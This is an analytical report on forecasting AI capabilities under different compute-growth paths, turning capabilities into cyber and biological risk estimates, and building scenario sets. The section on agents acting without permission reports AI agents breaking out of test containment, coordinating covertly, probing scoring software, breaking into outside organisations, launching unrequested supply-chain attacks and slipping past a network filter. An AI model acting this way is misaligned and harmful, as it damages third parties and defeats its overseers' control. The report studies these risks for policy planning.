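| Low (2x a year) | 62 months (April 2031) | 35 months (January 2029) |

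The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the choice of path. AI reaches month-long tasks slightly sooner on the low path with a four-month doubling time than on the middle path with a seven-month doubling time.

These figures probably overstate the delays because their baseline, fivefold growth, describes the compute used in the largest training runs, while the model's input is a developer's total R&D compute. In the OpenAI data behind the model, R&D compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year if the horizon doubles every seven months. If that is the right baseline, a developer whose R&D compute doubled every year would also double its horizon every year. It would reach month-long tasks in 46 months instead of 62, or in 29 months if its R&D compute tripled every year. A unit that uses this model should therefore convert its scenarios to R&D compute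 first.

### Has the trend already changed?

The model assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate, but recent growth looks faster. Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore raise an AI model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, would take much more improvement.

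This could explain some of the rapid growth up to early 2025, when leading models were crossing the easy range, but it cannot explain the following year's growth, which was all above that range. In the 12 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold, doubling roughly every 3.4 months.

The shift to reasoning models may explain why the length of tasks AI can do has recently doubled every four months instead of every seven. Faster growth in compute does not seem to be the reason, at least at OpenAI. The company's projected R&D spending rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. With Dean's 1.4-fold improvement in compute per dollar, its R&D compute would have grown about 2.5-fold, which is slower than the earlier trend. The compute savings from reasoning models should stop growing once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. The seven-month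 rate might then be a better guide to the years after 2027 than the four-month rate, although nobody can yet confirm this from the data.

The spending projections are also out of date, because OpenAI has since raised its plans. If horizon and R&D compute grow at the same rate, giving OpenAI twice the projected compute in every future year would bring each milestone forward by the time the horizon takes to double. That is seven months at the old growth rate, or 20 months if compute were growing only 1.5-fold a year. A larger budget that then levels off would shorten the delay but not remove it. To remove it, OpenAI would have to keep its compute growing at the earlier rate after 2028.

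### When AI does the research

The most serious objection is that AI systems could take over part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assuming there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. They note that their forecasts hold only until one begins.

An appendix adds human labour to the equation for algorithmic progress, with a weight of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute. If OpenAI's staff continued to grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow so slowly. But AI agents could make the supply of research labour grow much faster, and the same equation can be used to estimate the effect roughly.

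| Growth in R&D compute | Growth in research labour | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.6x a year | 7.6 months |
| 2x a year | 1.6x a year | 15 months |
| 2x a year | 5x a year | 9.5 months |

In the last row, AI labour makes up for most of the slowdown in compute.

Whether progress would then run away depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. If the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the strength of this feedback is the labour weight multiplied by λ/β, or 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64. Because this is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and progress slows if compute stops growing. Progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips if the figure were above 1. Better algorithms may also make each AI worker more skilled and cheaper to run, which would raise the figure. The inputs are estimates for a single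 company, so 0.64 is weak evidence that runaway progress is impossible.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has built a forecasting model that allows for this feedback. Like Whitfill and colleagues, the group starts from METR's horizon, which it calls "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The AI Futures Model uses the trend to estimate when AI systems will be able to take over coding in AI research. In the model, automated coding then speeds up experiments, though compute still limits how many experiments researchers can run. AI systems also get better at choosing which experiments to run, and the resulting improvements in algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research.

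The two models' forecasts differ most when the slowdown comes late. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slower compute growth after 2028 delays distant milestones by years. In the AI Futures Model, better algorithms can replace much of the missing compute if AI systems have automated most research by then. An early slowdown would cause substantial delays in both models, because it would also postpone the automation of research.

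### How strong is the feedback?

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without using AI.

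The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version, doubling the index's rate of increase would halve the time the horizon takes to double.

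Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better by comparison.

Others read the public data differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) argues that the data fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

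METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is a problem for forecasts based on the size of training runs, but less so for Whitfill and colleagues, who treat total R&D compute as the driver. A developer can increase that total by running more experiments, without training larger models.

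Staff surveys suggest much larger gains, but they are poor evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing.

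OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer among 101 staff was 40% of their team or 30% of their compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Losing 40% of a team would undo about 13 months of hiring at 1.6-fold annual growth, while losing 30% of compute would undo less than four months of growth at 3.3-fold a year.

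In the same data, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Most staff credited people with the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If people still have to choose what to try, the feedback in the AI Futures Model will be weaker than it would be under full automation.

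AI agents' time horizons on real work are also far shorter than those METR measures. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas METR-style extrapolations would suggest six to nine hours. Part of the gap arises because specialists finish tasks in their own field much faster than the people METR timed. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

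OpenAI's figures suggest that the length of tasks agents can complete reliably is growing more slowly than the length they can complete half the time. From March to the autumn, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the type METR uses, fitted to the two success rates for each period, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours by the autumn. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very rough because each curve is based on only two points, and staff may have given the agents harder tasks over time. Still, a unit that tracked only the 50% horizon would overestimate how much work people could hand over without checking it.

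The METR assessment has nonetheless changed some forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating that scenario as the baseline.

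The low compute path slows horizon growth by a factor of 2.3, so if AI doubled the pace of progress, it would nearly cancel the slowdown. AI could then do month-long tasks after about 31 months instead of 62, compared with 27 on the high path without any speed-up. But AI agents also need compute. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, or around $600,000 over a working year. Developers on the low path would have less compute for both agents and experiments, so they probably could not get the full speed-up.

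A foresight unit should map each compute scenario twice, once assuming that AI's contribution to research stays at its present level and once assuming that it grows. To find out which version is closer to reality, it could ask developers each quarter for their R&D compute, their spending on research agents and the agents' success rates by length of task. If R&D compute slowed but the length of tasks AI can do kept growing at the old rate, that would be strong evidence that AI labour had begun to replace compute.

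## From capabilities to risks

Suppose the map shows that by early 2028 an AI system will be able to complete a month-long software project. An official reading it still does not know how much harm to expect, because the same skill could be used to rebuild a hospital's booking system or break into it. A break-in requires either someone who wants to attack the hospital and has access to a capable enough system, or an AI system that acts without permission. The hospital's network must also have a weakness, and its staff must fail to stop the intrusion in time.

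*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Conversely, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, warns against assuming that a model with unremarkable general test scores poses little risk, since it may still be willing and able to help with a cyberattack.

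### The last link in the chain

Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to loss, capability and risk. The link between capability and risk is weak partly because greater capability can both raise and lower risk. A more capable model can help with worse crimes, and people trust it with more important work, so its failures do more harm. But it also makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick. Heim and Koessler write that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. For example, a hospital's triage model might advise 100 patients a day and give bad advice to one in 100. If a better model gives bad advice to only one in 1,000, the hospital might use it for 2,000 patients a day. The error rate would fall by 90%, but the number of patients who get bad advice would double from one a day to two.

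### How to build a risk model

A risk model connects a capability to a harm through a series of steps and estimates how likely each one is. The method comes from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated how likely each one was and combined the probabilities. Engineers can do this because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so AI risk modellers choose a few scenarios and work those out in detail.

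Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. For each one they specified an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who steal secrets. The researchers then estimated:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

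To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage, given that the attacker got through the one before. They first used incident data and expert review to set the model's numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem.

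AI matters most at the stages where attackers usually fail. If attackers already get through a stage 95% of the time, a perfect AI tool can raise their overall success rate by only about 5%. If they get through a stage only 20% of the time, the tool could raise their overall success rate fivefold. A test is therefore most useful to a risk modeller when it measures the skill required at a stage where attackers usually fail.

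### From a test score to a probability

An earlier SaferAI pilot shows how researchers can link a stage of an attack to a test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at one stage of one attack. Criminals have entered a large company's systems using a deceptive email and now have to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%.

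The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each problem, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could reliably solve that problem but none of the harder ones. The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

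The evidence behind these figures is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers also excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question.

The example below uses the pilot's 25% for the malware stage, and every other number is invented. Fifty criminal groups each attack 40 companies a year, which makes 2,000 attempts. They get into the network 40% of the time, install working malware in 25% of those cases and reach their goal in 60% of the cases that remain. Their overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 6%, so they succeed 120 times a year. Each success costs the victim $5 million.

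| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 2,000 | 6% | $5 million | $600 million |
| AI raises success at the malware stage to 50% | 2,000 | 12% | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Defenders also use AI | 2,000 | 8% | $4 million | $640 million |
| Attackers also double their attempts | 4,000 | 8% | $4 million | $1.28 billion |

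In the third row, defenders stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and recover faster from the rest, which almost cancels the attackers' gain. In the fourth, attackers use AI to attempt twice as many attacks, and the damage exceeds $1.2 billion again. The AI system could have the same Cybench score in the last three rows.

The estimates are also very uncertain. If experts know each of the four factors only to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the $600 million in the first row becomes a range of roughly $150 million to $2.4 billion. If all four errors go in the same direction, the range is about $40 million to $9.6 billion. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking the assumption is laborious because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related.

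### What the nine models found

For the full study, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. Even for this one attack, each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and written reasons, and then do a second round after a group discussion. For the other eight attacks, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different experts.

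Expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine attacks, and it increased the most for amateur phishing. It rose further with an AI system that could solve every problem in the two test sets. The increase came mainly from a higher chance of success in some attacks, and mainly from more attackers or greater damage in others.

In the remaining two attacks, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell with current AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, which often gave much narrower ranges than the original data. That removed some of the most expensive outcomes from the average, so the fall is only weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

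Human experts also made estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates, the increase in total damage based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found a similar pattern. On one set of probability questions, a simulated panel using GPT-5.1 differed from a human panel by five percentage points, less than two human panels differed from each other. Simulated and human panels agreed less about the numbers of attackers and attempts. A foresight unit could use language models for quick first estimates of probabilities, but it should ask people about quantities.

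Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They left out any response from defenders and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system. They also had no test for some important skills, such as deceiving people, so they inferred those from hacking tests. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, who appears to be one of the researchers, says the main limitation is probably the reliance on two benchmarks.

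Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with another that models attackers, safeguards and defences as a single network and calculates the probability that harm crosses a fixed threshold. The network model includes defence from the start, but its standard form cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after a new defence appears.

### Cyberattacks

Risk models depend on evidence, and some domains have much more of it than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds based on expected harm and tries to calculate them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The calculation for cyberattacks could draw on public incident data and simulated attacks. The paper concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a minimum figure.

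The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of cyber test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a flaw planted by the testers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks in a suite of 95 tasks, according to the BIS, an organisation of central banks. That was more than any earlier model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher a few weeks later.

AISI's other test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. It is closer to a risk model because the model must complete every stage to succeed. A newer version of Mythos was the first model to clear all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It revised this to 4.7 months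 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not yet say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Such rapid progress makes the estimates behind a risk model outdated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two did not show this, because both models scored close to the maximum. SaferAI's estimates stop where an AI system solves every problem, so they could not distinguish two such models either.

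AI companies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level set in advance that triggers extra safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model was High in cybersecurity if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a launch as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

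A threshold like this describes what a model can do but not who can use it. According to Axios, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities, so it restricted access as capability rose. In the worked example, safeguards that kept AI from nine in ten attackers would cut the added damage from $600 million a year to $60 million. The benefit would last only until attackers got around the safeguards or found an unrestricted model of similar ability.

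Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, but they also have to repair them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that AI could uncover flaws faster than organisations can deal with them. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, which attackers can then exploit on any system whose owner has not yet installed the update. A foresight unit should therefore track both what the newest model can do and how long hospitals and power companies take to install updates.

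GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the harm from a capability without predicting when it will arrive. The research organisation asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters how the risk from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, would change if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits. Under that assumption, the respondents' median probability of at least one worm attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled. Their median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

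GovAI ran this small pilot survey in 2025, before Mythos, so the numbers need updating. But its format suits a compute map well, because we can take the capability's date from the scenario and the harm that would follow from the survey.

Someone still has to decide how much extra harm is too much. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* provides a baseline for that decision and raises the question of whether, for example, a 10% rise in cybercrime should trigger safeguards. Risk models cannot answer this question, because the answer depends on how much harm a society is willing to tolerate.

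### Biology

In biology, the gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is wider. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons, with or without language models. On several tests, novices with AI did better than experts. The paper also cites an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems. A map based on these results would show a large increase in risk.

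A randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices found no significant uplift from mid-2025 AI models on its main measure. A trial of this size can miss a substantial effect, so the result does not show that uplift was zero. If half of the participants used AI and 5% of the others succeeded, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 20%. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

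Both results could be true if novices struggle mainly with practical work. A risk modeller would use the computer-based tests for the planning stage and the laboratory trial for the practical stage. In an invented example, AI might raise the success rate in planning from 20% to 80% while the success rate in the laboratory stayed at 1%. The overall chance of success would still be small, but it would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. A fourfold rise matters for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

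Past incidents are little help in estimating biological risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that biological risks, unlike fraud and cyberattacks, have not yet appeared in frequent incidents. Even a decade without an attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because if the chance of an attack were 5% a year, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years. A foresight unit should therefore give a wide range for biological risk on every compute path and focus on repeating the laboratory trial with newer models.

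### AI agents that act without permission

An AI agent can cause harm even when nobody has asked it to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than steal the answers.

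At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Less capable agents would probably have failed to break in, so capability mattered. But the agents also had to attempt something that nobody had authorised, and the barriers around them had to fail. A simple model of this risk is:

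escapes = agent runs × chance of an unauthorised attempt × chance that containment fails

In a hypothetical example, a developer might run a million agent tasks a day, with one in 100,000 leading to an unauthorised attempt. If containment stops 99% of attempts, one gets through every ten days on average. Running ten times as many agents would raise that to one a day if nothing else changes. Inference capacity therefore affects this risk directly, even if the largest training run stays the same size.

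The chance of an unauthorised attempt can also differ between models. AISI ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

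These figures include only successful attacks, so Astra may have tried more often, succeeded more often when it tried, or both. Developers can train a model to attempt fewer such attacks, while better containment helps against a model that is good at them. Because the remedies differ, a foresight unit should ask testers to report attempts and successes separately.

Containment needs regular testing too. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. All of these incidents happened in the companies' own tests and training runs, so a map that includes only risks that arise after a model goes on sale would miss them.

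### Objections to compute as a guide to risk

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Rising efficiency and the example of GPT-5 support her argument. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as an easy first filter to pick out the few models that need closer examination. Tests of those models would then determine the safeguards.

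They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues also treat a threshold as a filter in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and want regulators to have a way to update it.

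A foresight unit could likewise use compute to decide which years and paths need attention. It cannot test future AI models, so it needs risk models to examine those years and paths more closely.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) argues that compute thresholds let too many dangerous models through. Puri, a researcher at RAND, looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on consumer devices. He broke past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a picture, and measured how much computing power a small model would need for each. Nearly all the campaigns could be run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for the most demanding one.

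Lower thresholds would not solve the problem. Puri also measured the computing power needed for legitimate uses, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. All of them needed more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary research and business.

Puri's simulation shows how much computing power a campaign needs, but not whether it would work. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that such small models can carry out these campaigns. Heim and Koessler intend thresholds only for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and want other rules to cover risks that depend mainly on how people use AI.

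Given Puri's result, a foresight unit should still show this group of harms separately on the map, with similar estimates on the low, middle and high paths. Criminals already have the hardware for these campaigns, so the size of the largest training run in 2030 will make little difference to what they can run. Vanschoren suggests adding tests of harmful behaviour as a second trigger for regulation, to catch individual models that a compute filter misses. To save money, regulators would require the most expensive tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

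In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from harm whatever the models can do. If they are right, a map that dates a harm from the first model capable of causing it will usually put that harm too early.

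Their argument is stronger for harms that require many organisations to adopt AI than for cyberattacks, because a criminal group does not need a procurement department's approval to use it. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If they are right, slow adoption would increase the risk by leaving hospitals and companies behind the attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on adoption, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.

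Resilience helps explain how a compute path could change the amount of harm. In the worked example, AI adds $600 million a year to the damage until defenders catch up. Suppose the added damage begins when AI can do month-long tasks and ends when defenders finish upgrading their systems in December 2029. If time horizons have been doubling every four months, AI reaches that level in May 2027 on the high path and in January 2029 on the low path. The added damage is about $1.6 billion on the high path and $550 million on the low path. Defenders on the high path could reduce it to $550 million by finishing their upgrades in April 2028.

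## How scenario sets are built, and how earlier ones compare with events

In the hacking example, the damage depended on how fast compute grew and when defenders finished upgrading their systems. A full map would need many more assumptions, such as who can download the strongest models and whether governments restrict them. Ten yes-or-no assumptions already produce 1,024 possible futures, so anyone building a scenario set has to leave most of them out.

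### Grids, stories and conditional forecasts

Analysts build a grid of scenarios by picking a few variables, giving each a small number of values and writing a scenario for every combination. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid to work out what governments must be able to do in an AI crisis. It divides each of four threats (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and concentration of power) by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm. That makes eight scenarios per threat, or 32 in all.

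A grid keeps analysts from choosing only the kinds of scenario they are used to. Mengesha and colleagues cite a US list of 15 national planning scenarios that skewed preparations because 12 of them concerned terrorism. But a grid gives a far-fetched combination as much space as a likely one. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities, and where several scenarios fitted one cell they chose the more severe, so their grid shows a range of crises but not which to expect.

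The best-known single story is *AI 2027*, which its authors call their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows a fictional American company as it automates its own research during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but details give people specific hypotheses to examine. As details add up, the whole story becomes much less likely. If a story contains ten independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

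A single story can also hide disagreement among its authors. The timeline of *AI 2027* was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, but co-author Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030.

Conditional forecasts predict what AI will be able to do by a given date if compute grows at a given rate. For example, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that slower compute growth would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. This design suits Juijn's proposal best, because each compute path can serve as the condition. But only one path comes true, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. A foresight unit could partly get around this by comparing developers. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's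 threefold, so the unit could check forecasts for different growth rates against different companies in the same year, though differences in the companies' methods would also affect the results.

### What climate researchers keep apart

Climate researchers describe emissions and society separately, then combine them. One family of pathways specifies how much extra heat greenhouse gases will trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. Another, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), describes population, income, education and relations between countries. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines a world where social trends continue much as before with 4.5 watts of extra heating. Some combinations are impossible or nearly so. Modellers found no way to limit the heating to 2.6 watts in SSP3, a world of rival nations.

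Because the scenarios separate warming from social conditions such as poverty and weak institutions, researchers can tell how much of the harm comes from each. In the hacking example, if defenders on the high path finished their upgrades 20 months sooner, that would prevent as much of the added damage as moving to the low path. Doing both would prevent all of it.

The analogy with climate scenarios fails in three places. First, physics limits how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide can cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C, so the top of the range is less than twice the bottom. No comparable law limits what a FLOP can achieve, and raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year multiplies projected effective compute in 2030 by 412.

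AI's commercial results also quickly affect how much compute gets built. This year's AI revenue pays for next year's chips, whereas warming has little effect on emissions within a decade. An analyst can't freely combine fivefold growth in compute with models that nobody wants to buy, because investors would stop paying for the chips. Finally, the effect of a chip depends on who controls it, while a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

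A foresight unit can still treat compute and social conditions as separate variables if it adds a third for how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Three compute paths, two rates of algorithmic progress and two sets of social conditions would make 12 combinations, few enough for a small team to check one by one.

### The 2025 study

In July 2025, Juijn and three colleagues, with Bengüsu Özcan as first author, published *Advanced AI: Possible futures*. In it, his think tank, by then renamed, tried out what he had proposed a year earlier. The team used morphological analysis, which handles more variables than fit on a two-axis chart. Analysts list the variables, give each a set of possible values, generate every combination and discard those that make no sense.

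According to the methodology published by the Centre for Future Generations, the team began with 25 candidate parameters, though its tables list only 22. It kept those that mattered to major decisions and lay in the middle of the causal chain. For example, it dropped a global recession as too far upstream, because a recession would affect AI mainly by making it harder to fund. It dropped job losses as too far downstream, because they would follow largely from how autonomous AI systems became.

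Nine parameters remained:

- AI agents are economically useful.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails on closed models prevent large-scale misuse.
- Somebody knows how to align AI systems that people can no longer supervise.
- The US has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP.
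- The US and China are in an escalating AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

The team treated each of the nine as true or false, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. Keeping all 25 would have given about 34 million. To reduce the 512, the team looked for pairs and triplets of values that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. The methodology describes four such exclusions, which together leave 210 combinations.

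The remaining steps relied on judgement. The team grouped the candidates that were left into about ten storylines, because it thought more would overwhelm readers, and revised them after feedback from outside experts. For example, the Arms Race scenario originally ended in war, and the team added a second ending, a lasting stand-off, in response to the feedback. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

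| Scenario | Endings | Initial growth in the largest training run | Implied largest run of 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5x a year | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | 3x | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25x | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | 3.25x | 1.5 × 10^27 |
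| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5x | 1.6 × 10^27 |

### Rules that contradict the definitions

Three of the four exclusions don't fit the parameters as the team defined them. One removes every future that has a narrow US lead, a clear front-runner and no multilateral agreement. The table of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than one year over China, but the text of the exclusion defines it as at least one year. Under the table's definition, the exclusion makes sense for an American front-runner, which cannot be a year ahead of everybody and less than a year ahead of China. Under the other definition, a narrow US lead and a clear front-runner are compatible, and the team would have excluded a plausible future.

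The table's version is therefore probably the intended one. But an American developer that trails China is also "less than 1 year ahead", so the exclusion removes every future in which a Chinese company is the clear front-runner and no agreement exists.

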